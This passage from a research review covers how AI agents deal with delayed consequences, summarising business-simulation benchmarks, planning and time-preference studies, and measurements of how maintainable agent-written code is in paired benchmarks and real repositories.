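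Yan and colleagues also measured the costs an agent imposes on other companies by replacing one agent at a time with the rule and running the market again. When Sol ran a company instead of the rule, that company's result improved by about $132,000, but the other seven companies' combined result worsened by about $221,000. When GPT-6 Astra ran a company, the other companies did better as well. These are averages over only three simulated economies, and Sol's effect on the whole market was positive in some and negative in others.

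Other long tests add evidence on both sides. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulated firm survived every run managed by human experts but only 16% of those managed by models, so the task was hard but feasible. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents running a start-up failed because they took on too much work at once. *E-Commerce Bench* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview negotiated lower and lower prices with its suppliers over a simulated year, which suggests that it learned from earlier rounds.

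### Choosing one step at a time

An agent may neglect later effects because of how it chooses actions, regardless of its goals. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a model reasoning step by step tends to pick the next action that looks best at the time. They call this a step-wise greedy policy and prove three results about it.

Suppose a greedy agent scores action A above action B as its next step. We can always construct a world where A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads, one step later, to an arbitrarily large reward. The agent picks A and gets nothing.

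Considering more options does not solve this. Beam search keeps several partial plans, say the ten with the best scores so far. If ten worthless first steps all score higher than the right one, the search discards the right one before finding the reward it leads to. But in some worlds, both methods earn no reward while an agent that simulates just one step ahead makes the best possible choice.

To see how often this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues used questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. They made sure that a correct route existed and set traps, which were first steps that looked good but led to poor results. Greedy choice fell into the trap 55.6% of the time and beam search 71.9%. Simple lookahead reduced this to 23.6%, and their own method, FLARE, reduced it to 17.8%. FLARE simulates three steps, uses the outcomes to re-evaluate the first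 step, takes that step and then plans again.

The researchers also set the first step themselves, making it either correct or a trap. All the methods they compared did about equally well after a correct first step, and all of them failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the early choice caused the later failure.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to current agents. The proofs describe the worst case, where a step's score can be unrelated to its later value. If a model has learned in training which first steps tend to turn out well, choosing the best-looking step can work very well. Wang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, support this. FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary step-by-step agent, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search.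 The network experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

Lookahead search also covers only a limited stretch of time. In SMB Bench, GPT-6 Astra made about 26 model calls per simulated day, so a search three calls deep would not get past the same morning, while customers cut their orders over weeks. An agent could search in week-long steps instead, but it would need to predict how customers react, which most agents in that test failed to work out.

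### Do models prefer money sooner?

A more direct approach is to offer a model a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Researchers often describe the answers with a hyperbolic curve, where an amount x received after d days is worth x / (1 + kd) today. A higher k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared models with a human k of about 0.013, at which $100 in 30 days is worth $72 now. The models' values were below 0.005, so by this measure they were more patient than people. At a k of 0.004, for example, the same $100 would be worth $89 now.

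An earlier paper, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found the reverse, with every model discounting future money more steeply than humans do. The difference may reflect real change, since the models and questions were different, but answers also vary a great deal within a single study. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shortened. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

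Waiting for a larger reward is sometimes the wrong choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the money was needed. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the first option would pay in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order in which the options were listed. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

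Such answers don't show that an agent will look after a codebase or a customer, because a questionnaire states both outcomes and both dates. The agents in SMB Bench had to discover that a later cost existed, connect it to their own actions and then keep paying to avoid it, and a patient model can fail at any of these steps.

### What a simulator leaves out

The people who build a simulator decide which actions have delayed effects, how long the delays are and how strong the effects are. Bansal and colleagues screened 42 candidate tasks and kept only those where ignoring a slow change would do noticeable damage and a remedy existed. This makes the test sensitive, but it also means the failure rates do not carry over to an ordinary business, where many slow changes are harmless and reacting to all of them would waste money. A simulator also can't reveal a delayed harm that its designers didn't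 think to include, such as staff losing the ability to check an agent's work.

CEO-Bench's final score counts only the cash held on day 500, so it leaves out later consequences. Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through, yet they rank second and third. This may be good play under the rules, since payments after day 500 don't count. But someone who took over Sol's company the next day would have $11.3 million and no customers. SMB Bench reduces the problem with its 28-day charge for lost orders, but it charges the agent no more for an account that would have taken a year to win back than for one that would have returned after a month.

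A tester can measure effects that appear after the agent's last day by handing each company over to the same fixed rule, running the simulation for another year and comparing the companies' earnings. Varying the end date and hiding it from the agent also helps. If an agent treats customers worse as a known end date approaches, but not when the date is hidden, the end date is affecting its behaviour.

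## Testing coding agents on code they have already changed

While designers of a simulated business have to invent what customers do months later, testers of coding agents can use real later events, because a software project's history records which changes people needed next. Most benchmarks discard that information. Human annotators checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified for a clear description and correct tests, but each problem starts from human-written code, so an agent loses no points for changes that would make later work on the project harder.

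When an agent builds on its own code from task to task, a drop in its success rate doesn't show that the earlier code caused it, because the later tasks may be harder. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the first tasks in a set of projects and 40% of the third tasks, which it starts from its own code. If it would solve 45% of the third tasks when starting from human code, then 15 points of the 20-point drop come from difficulty and five from the code it inherited.

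### The same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures this effect with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 open-source Python projects. Each task is a change that the project's programmers made, with a written instruction and hidden tests. Most tasks are small, and the typical human patch changes 17 lines in one file.

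Before testing any agent, the researchers applied the three human patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that task and all earlier ones. They kept the sequence only if every test passed, except tests of behaviour that a later patch changed on purpose. So if one of these required tests fails when an agent does the work, the agent's changes are at fault.

The agent does the first task once, then does the second task twice, starting once from the programmers' patch for the first task and once from its own. It also does the third task twice, once on top of two of the programmers' patches and once on top of two of its own. The two runs of each repeated task have the same instruction, model, limits and hidden tests, and each run is a new session, so only the code carries over. The difference in success between the two runs measures how much building on its own earlier patches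 lowers the agent's success.

Chance also affects the results, since Pan and colleagues ran each version only once. The first task starts from identical code in both settings, so they could use it to check how much chance mattered. On that task, the agent-history runs did 1.8 points better.

The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks. The table shows how often a run ended with all old and new tests passing, and how the gap changes when only the new task counts.

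| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, human history | All tests pass, agent history | Gap, all tests | Gap, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and next task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

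The 5.6-point drop on new tasks appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and it grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Agents failed more often on code they had already changed, but when both runs succeeded, the two used about the same amount of computing.

Two-thirds of the agents' starting points contained an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of earlier behaviour failed before the new task began. In 28% of these cases the agent had produced no valid patch for the previous task. In another 38% the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% it lacked a name or function signature that the tests expected.

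The 14-point figure partly reflects how the score is defined. An agent that inherits a failing test can score only by fixing something it wasn't asked to fix, and it can't see the test. Scores on the new task alone don't have this problem, and they still dropped by 7.6 points, so the inherited failures did make the new task harder.

Many of these failures also reflect unfinished work rather than damage to the code. On average, the agents solved 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from a failed first attempt. A firm with good tests would have sent those failed patches back, so the results describe a project that accepts whatever its agent submits.

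### Two pairs, worked through

One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The programmers wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file, which keeps the newline at the end of each line. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead split the string into lines and lost the newlines, and the hidden tests failed.

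The second task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the programmers' code, but reused the line-splitting method and failed when it started from its own. The first run shows that the agent could do the task, but in the second run its earlier code gave it a bad example to follow. A benchmark that resets the code would have recorded only the success.

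In a pair from the library parse_crontab, the agent had to make the library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function xrange. The programmers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks, so the problem did not show until the third. By then, the file contained newer code that relied on the programmers' definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed under the agent's history.

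This second case probably overstates the harm. People wrote the newer code for a file that already had the replacement. If they had been working on the agent's version, the program would have crashed the first time they ran it, and they could have added the definition in a minute. Replaying a project's history on top of different code can create conflicts that the programmers would have noticed and avoided.

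### How far the gap disappears

When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task was not already done, the agents did 2.7 points better from their own history, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues therefore blame failing tests rather than less maintainable code. They also compared six properties of the earlier patches, such as size and complexity, and none predicted when an agent's history would hurt the next task, although there were only 36 such cases.

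The interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point only on the stricter measure, which counts old and new tests together. On the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points and the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so the data are consistent with a true disadvantage of three points.

These 619 pairs are also a favourable selection. They include only cases where the agent's earlier work passed hidden tests, and the tasks were easier, since agents starting from human code succeeded more than twice as often here as in the failing group. The result shows that an agent patch that passes thorough tests is a sound base for the next agent, but not that the patches in the other two-thirds would be equally sound if someone repaired them to pass. A researcher could test this by making the smallest repair that gets the failing tests to pass and then rerunning the next task.

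### A gap in code that passes its tests

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026), another paired experiment, found a drawback even in agent code that passes its tests. Its method, CodeThread, turns an existing benchmark problem into two steps. First, the researchers delete the bodies of certain functions and ask an agent to write them again from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original passed and does not already solve the benchmark problem. An agent then tries to solve that problem twice, once with the human-written functions and once with the agent-written ones.

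The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. The models did better on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 13.1 points, and better on agent code in three. The remaining comparison was a tie. Some of these figures come from small samples. On the smallest benchmark, with 16 shared problems, a gap of 6.2 points is a difference of one problem. Adding up the full counts gives about 53% success on human code and 48% on agent code.

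*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the same two-step design and the same four models, with drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points. It is almost certainly an earlier version of the same work, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The listing emphasises that agent code was longer and more complex, but in the later paper's tests, length and complexity mostly did not explain the failures.

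For that analysis, Patel and colleagues took the problems that an agent solved on only one of the two versions. Four standard measures of complexity and length, applied to the code from the first step, did not predict which version that would be. But where the agent had changed how its functions checked their inputs or handled errors, the odds that it would be the human version were 1.8 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the original code raised an error. Both versions pass because no existing test covers the difference, but the next change may depend on the error.

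Even this explains only part of the gap. An AI judge attributed 54 of 262 failures, about a fifth, to differences between the agent's functions and those written by humans. Three-quarters of the failures had some other cause that the researchers did not identify.

One experiment found no clear penalty for building on passing agent code, and the other found a penalty of about five points. Some of this difference may come from how each experiment defined "passing". SWE-Maintain required the code to pass hidden tests for the change the agent had just made, whereas CodeThread used the project's existing tests, which may not cover the details an agent gets wrong. CodeThread also used older models. Models may also have seen the original projects during training, which would make human code easier for them to extend. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility for their own study, but argue that it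 would also have produced a gap in the passing group.

### Many extensions in a row

A slow decline may not show within two or three steps. *SlopCodeBench*, in its May 2026 version, has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. An agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it at each later stage. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to make it handle JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the program at the first stage has to rewrite them at the second.

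The benchmark tracks two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight:

Weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with more than 10 paths, where a function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. If a program has one main function of 100 lines and 16 paths, and four helpers of 25 lines and 4 paths each, the main function weighs 16 × 10 = 160 and each helper weighs 4 × 5 = 20, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67. Splitting the main function into pieces with 10 paths or fewer would reduce erosion to zero.

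Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Average erosion was 0.68, against 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 against 0.19. The agents' code also declined several times faster per step, but this comparison is loose because a stage adds a whole set of features, while a human commit (one saved change) may alter a few lines. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

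Telling the agent to write better code helped at the start, but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate, except with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.5, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The tidier programs were not more reliable. GPT-5.5 passed all tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages with the plain prompt and 9.2% with the tidy-code prompt. These results don't fit well with the idea that untidy code made later stages fail, although the prompt may have distracted the agent in other ways.

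Broken earlier behaviour is a better candidate. GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements at 28.1% of stages, but in nearly half of those cases the program failed a test from an earlier stage. The ratio is much the same for GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest full pass rate, 16.3%, on the November 2026 leaderboard at *SlopCode Bench*, hosted by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. Its verbosity was only 0.16, below the average for human projects if the leaderboard counts wasteful lines as the paper did, but its erosion was 0.56, worse than GPT-5.5's. Erosion can also vary with the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the highest effort listed.

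*SWE-CI* follows projects for longer. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project, and the target is a version that came, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code. After each round, the benchmark measures how much of the gap in passing tests the agents have closed. If the old version passes 200 tests and the target passes 250, a round that ends at 240 scores 40/50 = 0.8. A round that ends below the starting point gets a negative score, so 190 passing tests would score −10/200 = −0.05.

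The final result, called EvoScore, is an average that gives more weight to later rounds:

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here aᵢ is the score after round i, and γ is at least 1, whereas a discount factor is usually at most 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both get 0.50 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the declining agent gets 0.46 and the improving one gets 0.54.

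Most of the 20 models tested completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Newer models did better than older ones from the same provider. But the agents were not allowed to run tests, and an agent that can run them should catch many of these breakages before it submits.

Neither benchmark reruns a late stage starting from human-written code. Scores can therefore fall because the requirements get harder, because the inherited code is worse, or both. The paired design separates these two causes.

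### Untidy code or broken behaviour

A deployer's spending should depend on whether the debt lies in untidy code or in broken behaviour. Running all the old tests at merge catches much of the broken behaviour, but poorly structured code can pass them, so someone has to review the design.

Agents take structural shortcuts. *Needle in the Repo* tested 23 combinations of model and tool on 21 small C++ tasks, checking both behaviour and structure. In 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%), the code passed every behaviour test but failed the structural check. The strongest agents, based on GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed both checks on 12 of the 21 tasks.

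In one task, a program already had code for validating search filters, and the agent had to make it accept a new short form such as "status=open, priority=3". The maintainable solution is to convert the short form and pass it to the existing code, but it is tempting to write a second validator instead. None of the 23 entries passed. The structural check looks for telltale text, such as a function that converts text to numbers in the wrong file, so it could reject an unusual but good design. Nobody changed the code afterwards, so the benchmark identifies likely future costs but does not measure them.

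*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six pairs of projects that behave the same but differ in tidiness. Agents had created each pair by either messing up a clean project or cleaning up a messy one. Claude attempted 33 tasks, ten times on each version, and did equally well on both. On the tidier code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so the lack of any effect on success goes against their employer's interest.

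These results suggest that broken behaviour is a bigger problem than untidy code when another agent makes the next few changes. Broken behaviour accounts for nearly all of the gap in SWE-Maintain and for about half of the otherwise successful stages that fail in SlopCodeBench. CodeThread's clearest signal is consistent with this, because a function that no longer raises an error has changed its behaviour even though no test detected the change. Untidiness shows up as a modest increase in computing costs.

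Untidy code may still explain some of the failures, though. Most of CodeThread's failures remain unexplained, and standard measures of complexity may miss the kind of untidiness that matters. Poor structure can also cause broken behaviour later. If a program has two validators for the same rule, somebody will eventually change one and forget the other. The resulting test failure would count as broken behaviour, although the original mistake was the duplication. Three tasks may be too few for this to happen often.

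### What each design can detect

| Test | What it compares | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Maintain | The same task on human and agent histories | Harm from the agent's own patches, with and without failing tests | Effects after the third task |
| CodeThread | The same task on two passing versions of some functions | Harm from differences that existing tests miss | Build-up over several changes |
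| *SlopCodeBench* | One agent's program at successive stages | Growing complexity, repetition and broken requirements | Whether poor structure caused the failures |
| *SWE-CI* | An agent's progress towards a later human version | How often new work breaks old behaviour | Whether later rounds were simply harder |
| *Needle in the Repo* | Finished code against a chosen design | Particular shortcuts that behaviour tests miss | Whether anyone pays for them later |

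Agents also do all the follow-up work in these experiments. Patel and colleagues left out people because recruiting enough programmers would have been impractical. The results are therefore limited evidence of how much work the code creates for human maintainers. An agent can read a 2,000-line function in seconds, whereas a person may need a morning, so structure that hardly slows an agent could take a human maintainer much longer to work with. Some problems could also affect agents more than people, since a programmer who knows the project may notice a broken rule that an agent would copy. Only studies of merged code in real projects and trials with human maintainers can provide the missing evidence.

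### A test procedure for a deployer

A deployer can run the paired test on its own code before choosing an agent or renewing a contract.

1. Choose sequences of three or more related changes from the project's history. Recent changes are best, because the model is less likely to have seen them in training. Apply the human patches in order and drop any sequence in which an old test fails without a good reason.
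2. Run every later task from both histories, in new sessions and with the same model, tools and limits. Run the first task twice from the same code to see how much results vary by chance.
3. Let the agent run the project's existing tests, as it would at work, but keep some tests hidden. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that patches accepted by a benchmark's tests can still fail the programmers' wider set, so the final check should use every test available.
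4. Add a third history in which a patch joins the code only if all visible tests pass. After a failure, give the agent the error report and one more attempt, then use the human patch. The difference between this history and the unfiltered one shows how much of the damage an ordinary merge check prevents. Include the cost of the extra attempts.
5. Give the human and agent versions the same empty, missing and malformed inputs and compare the results. This can reveal the changes in error handling that CodeThread linked to later failures.
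6. For each later task, record whether the new feature works, whether all old tests still pass, and how much time and computing the agent used. Report the tasks that started from passing code separately.
7. Repeat some of the final tasks with a different agent, and some with a programmer who doesn't know who wrote the code.

Small trials will not give a clear answer. In CodeThread, the two versions led to different outcomes in about 18% of pairs. At that rate, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about eight points, which is larger than the average gap in either paired study. A tester would need roughly 550 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points, and more if tasks from the same project tend to turn out alike. A firm that can't run that many can still learn a lot by counting the old tests that fail after each agent patch, since that count doesn't depend on a small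 difference between two success rates.

The firm can then add the measured gap to the list of what an agent leaves behind. Suppose it expects 200 follow-up tasks a year and finds a gap of five percentage points after its usual merge checks. About ten more tasks would then fail each year. If a programmer needs four hours to rescue each one, the maintenance team would spend 40 hours a year on problems caused by the agent's earlier patches, and the firm can charge those hours to the budget of whoever chose the agent.

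## Measuring the upkeep of agent-written code in real projects

Paired benchmarks show how much an agent's earlier patches can hinder later tasks, but in real projects people review patches, fix them and sometimes never touch them again. Public software projects keep a record of every change, so a researcher can take a line an agent added and find out who later changed it, when and often why.

### Following a line after the merge

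Researchers first have to work out which lines an agent wrote. Most studies rely on traces that agents leave, such as a bot's account name or a note naming Claude as co-author. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review and merging) that carried such traces. The agent had done substantial work in 89% of them, but 22% also contained substantial human work, and 6% were written entirely by humans. Code labelled as human can also contain undeclared AI-written parts, which makes agent and human code look more alike than they are.

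Agent-written code is most fairly compared with human code in the same project. A busy project may rewrite half its lines in a year, while a quiet one may rewrite a tenth. If agents work mostly in busy projects, their code will look short-lived even if it lasts as long as the human code there.

Some lines of code are still unchanged when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. Suppose researchers follow ten lines. Someone changes two of them 30 days after they were written. Three others were added late and are only 60 days old, still unchanged, when the study ends. Of the remaining five, someone changes one at 90 days. The share of lines that last past 90 days is 70% if the researchers count the three late lines as survivors, and 57% if they drop them. Survival analysis counts each line for as long as it was observed. Eight of ten lines survive day 30, and four of the five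 still under observation survive day 90, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

Researchers then compare agent-written and human-written lines with a hazard ratio, which is the chance that someone changes a previously untouched agent line at a given moment, divided by the same chance for a human line. A ratio below 1 means agent lines tend to last longer.

The result also depends on whether each line or each pull request counts as one unit. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of human code that has changed is 91% when counted by line and 1% when counted by pull request.

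### How long agent code lasts

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. When each pull request counted equally, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed by then, and the hazard ratio for agent lines compared with human lines in the same project was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so the difference could be due to chance. Equal weighting of lines gives large pull requests more influence, and a single one supplied 42% of the lines written by the coding agent Devin.

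The longer life of agent code came mainly from two agents, Copilot and Codex, and took time to appear. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after day 90.

GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, has made a widely repeated claim that developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of new code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. It based this claim on about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It measured the overall trend without separating out AI-written lines, and it has a commercial interest in persuading firms to track such trends. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the two-week figure was 9.6% for human lines, 12.0% for Devin, and 8.3% for the other four agents together.

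The same three researchers tested how far their conclusion depended on their method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), they ran 88 versions of the analysis, 44 on Devin's code and 44 on code from the other agents. The other agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 versions and less time in only one. For Devin, 40 versions showed no clear difference.

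That does not mean Devin's code is as durable as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so a comparison within projects could detect only a difference of at least about threefold. Lines in the same project also tend to change together, as when someone reformats a whole file. If the researchers had treated each line as independent evidence, they would have found Devin's code changing sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects. After accounting for lines changing together, they found this in only three.

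### Bug fixes and missing reviews

People change code to add features as well as to repair it, so a change does not necessarily mean the original work was poor. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and sorted later changes by purpose. Agent-written lines changed at about the same overall rate as human-written lines (ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but their rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher (interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

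Xia and Miller also tested whether six project features were linked to a larger difference between agent and human code. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with agent lines changing about 6% faster relative to human lines. This figure covers all changes, not just repairs. The six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and a team that skips reviews may also skip other precautions. A firm could test the link by randomly assigning agent patches to full or light review, then counting the repairs each group needs.

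Rahman and colleagues found less reason for concern when they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own projects. The ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when keyword rules sorted the changes and 1.37 when language models did, and neither was clearly different from 1. After they allowed for sorting errors, about a quarter of changes to both agent and human code fixed a defect. But their data end five months before Xia and Miller's, and Xia and Miller chose projects where agents were active for months, so extra repair work may depend on how heavily a project uses agents.

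Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests written either by people or by one of five agents, and found that projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as those by people. Code from the five agents overall was also less likely than human code to contain a suspicious security pattern, mainly because it had fewer hard-coded passwords. But Xia and Miller's scanner produced 1.5 times as many severe security warnings per line for agent code as for human code. The two studies covered different periods and looked for different patterns, so both results may be right.

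### Warnings and complexity

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked defects instead of lines of code. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 projects. They counted a new warning as an issue introduced by the AI if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. In total, they introduced 484,366 issues, 89% of which were code smells.

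The researchers then searched for each issue in the project's latest version. In the October 2026 edition of the paper, 22.7% of the issues they could track were still there. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that projects remove most issues early or leave them for a long time. Some of the missing issues may never have reached users, because the search covered every branch of a project, including drafts. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, about 86% of the reported issues were real and 85% of the labels for whether an issue had survived were right.

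Liu and colleagues didn't follow human commits in the same way, so these figures can't show whether AI-written code is worse than human code. People also leave warnings unresolved for years.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, matched 518 projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not, and compared how both groups changed over time. If warnings rose by 30% in the adopting projects and 10% in the others, for example, the estimated effect of adoption would be an 18% increase (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

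In projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, warnings rose by 18% and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard a program's branches and loops are to follow, rose by 35%. In projects that already used AI code editors, warnings rose by 19%, though that rise could be due to chance, and complexity rose by 43%. The analysis adjusted for program size, so longer programs alone shouldn't explain the increases.

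The projects new to AI gained speed, adding 77% more lines per month on average. Those that already used AI editors gained almost no speed, but their code still became more complex. That code was already unusually complex two months before the projects first used an agent, so part of the increase probably had another cause.

### A warning, a changed line and an hour of work

These findings can all be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose an agent writes a payment module with an overcomplicated function. A checker flags the function, but the warning stays for two years without taking up anyone's time because nobody needs to change that part. Another developer reformats 400 lines of the module in a minute. Later, a customer reports a wrong total, and a maintainer spends two days finding the cause and then corrects one line. In this example, the number of warnings or changed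 lines doesn't show how much time people spent on maintenance.

| Measure | Main result | How it can exaggerate upkeep | How it can miss upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a line changes | Agent code lasts about as long as human code, or longer | Reformatting and new features count | People may study code for hours and change little |
| Corrective changes | 49% more often in one study, no clear difference in another | A trivial fix counts as much as a difficult one | Nobody has found the fault yet |
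| Surviving warnings | 22.7% remain | Many never cause trouble | Checkers miss mistakes in the program's purpose |
| Complexity | 35% higher after adoption in projects new to AI | Nobody may need to edit the complex part | Simple code can still be wrong |

Code may last because it is sound, or just because it is in a part of the program that rarely changes. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent history predicted later changes better than the words in its code. Tests change less often than other code, and 36% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24% of human-written lines. Adjusting for this difference and for each file's history removed about a quarter of the apparent advantage of agent code.

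None of these repository studies measured the hours spent on upkeep. Surveys of developers and managers come closer, but many are by companies that have a commercial interest in the results. For example, Xia and Miller cite research by GitLab, which sells tools for controlling code and reported that firms generate AI code faster than they can control it. Accounts from people who use agents often leave out upkeep. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, written for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Doernenburg (2026) observes that reports of agents producing vast amounts of code rarely discuss even performance or security.

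A firm can collect better data on its own code by labeling each agent pull request at merge, pairing it with a human one of the same type, project and month, and linking every later repair to the change that caused it. Developers could record their time on a random sample of those repairs, including time spent reading and searching. The firm should follow the code for at least six months and average the results both per pull request and per line.

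A single project is rarely enough to compare the upkeep of agent-written and human-written code. In one project that Rahman and colleagues examined, 17% of agent lines and 93% of human lines had changed. In another, 73% of agent lines and 1% of human lines had changed, but the agent had written only 30 lines.

### Handing the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured hours directly in a controlled trial with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. New participants were then each given one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to understand, the second group should have needed longer to work on it.

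Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to finish their task, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The 37-minute difference could easily be chance, because its interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality scores were nearly the same for both groups. AI had cut the first developers' median task time by 31%, without making the code detectably harder for the next developers to work on.

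A trial of this size could still have missed a moderate increase in upkeep. The code itself also differed slightly. Developers made an already complex function worse in 55% of the AI-assisted solutions and 31% of the others. One participant in the first phase used AI to add 10,788 lines, while the most anyone added without it was 660. That solution had the second-highest quality score, but the score is an average over files and doesn't penalise length.

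Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common. The participants directed the assistants themselves and presumably understood much of what they submitted, whereas someone who approves an agent's pull request after a quick look may not. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score used in the trial, but the completion times don't depend on that score. Repeating the trial with code from current agents and a second task several months later would show whether the result still holds.

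### When upkeep uses up the time saved

Even if each line of agent code is no harder to maintain, a team that writes twice as much code has twice as much to maintain. James Shore, a software consultant, works out the consequences in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (2026). He assumes that each month of coding creates ten days of maintenance over the following year and five days every year after that, for as long as the code exists. He offers these numbers as the kind of estimate a group of developers might give, not as measurements.

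In the first month of a new project, the team spends all its time on new code. Maintaining that code then takes 10/12 of a day in each of the next twelve months, and the code from every later month adds its own share of maintenance. With 22 working days a month, the team can spend 96% of its time on new code in month 2 and 65% in month 12. From month 31, it spends more than half its time on maintenance.

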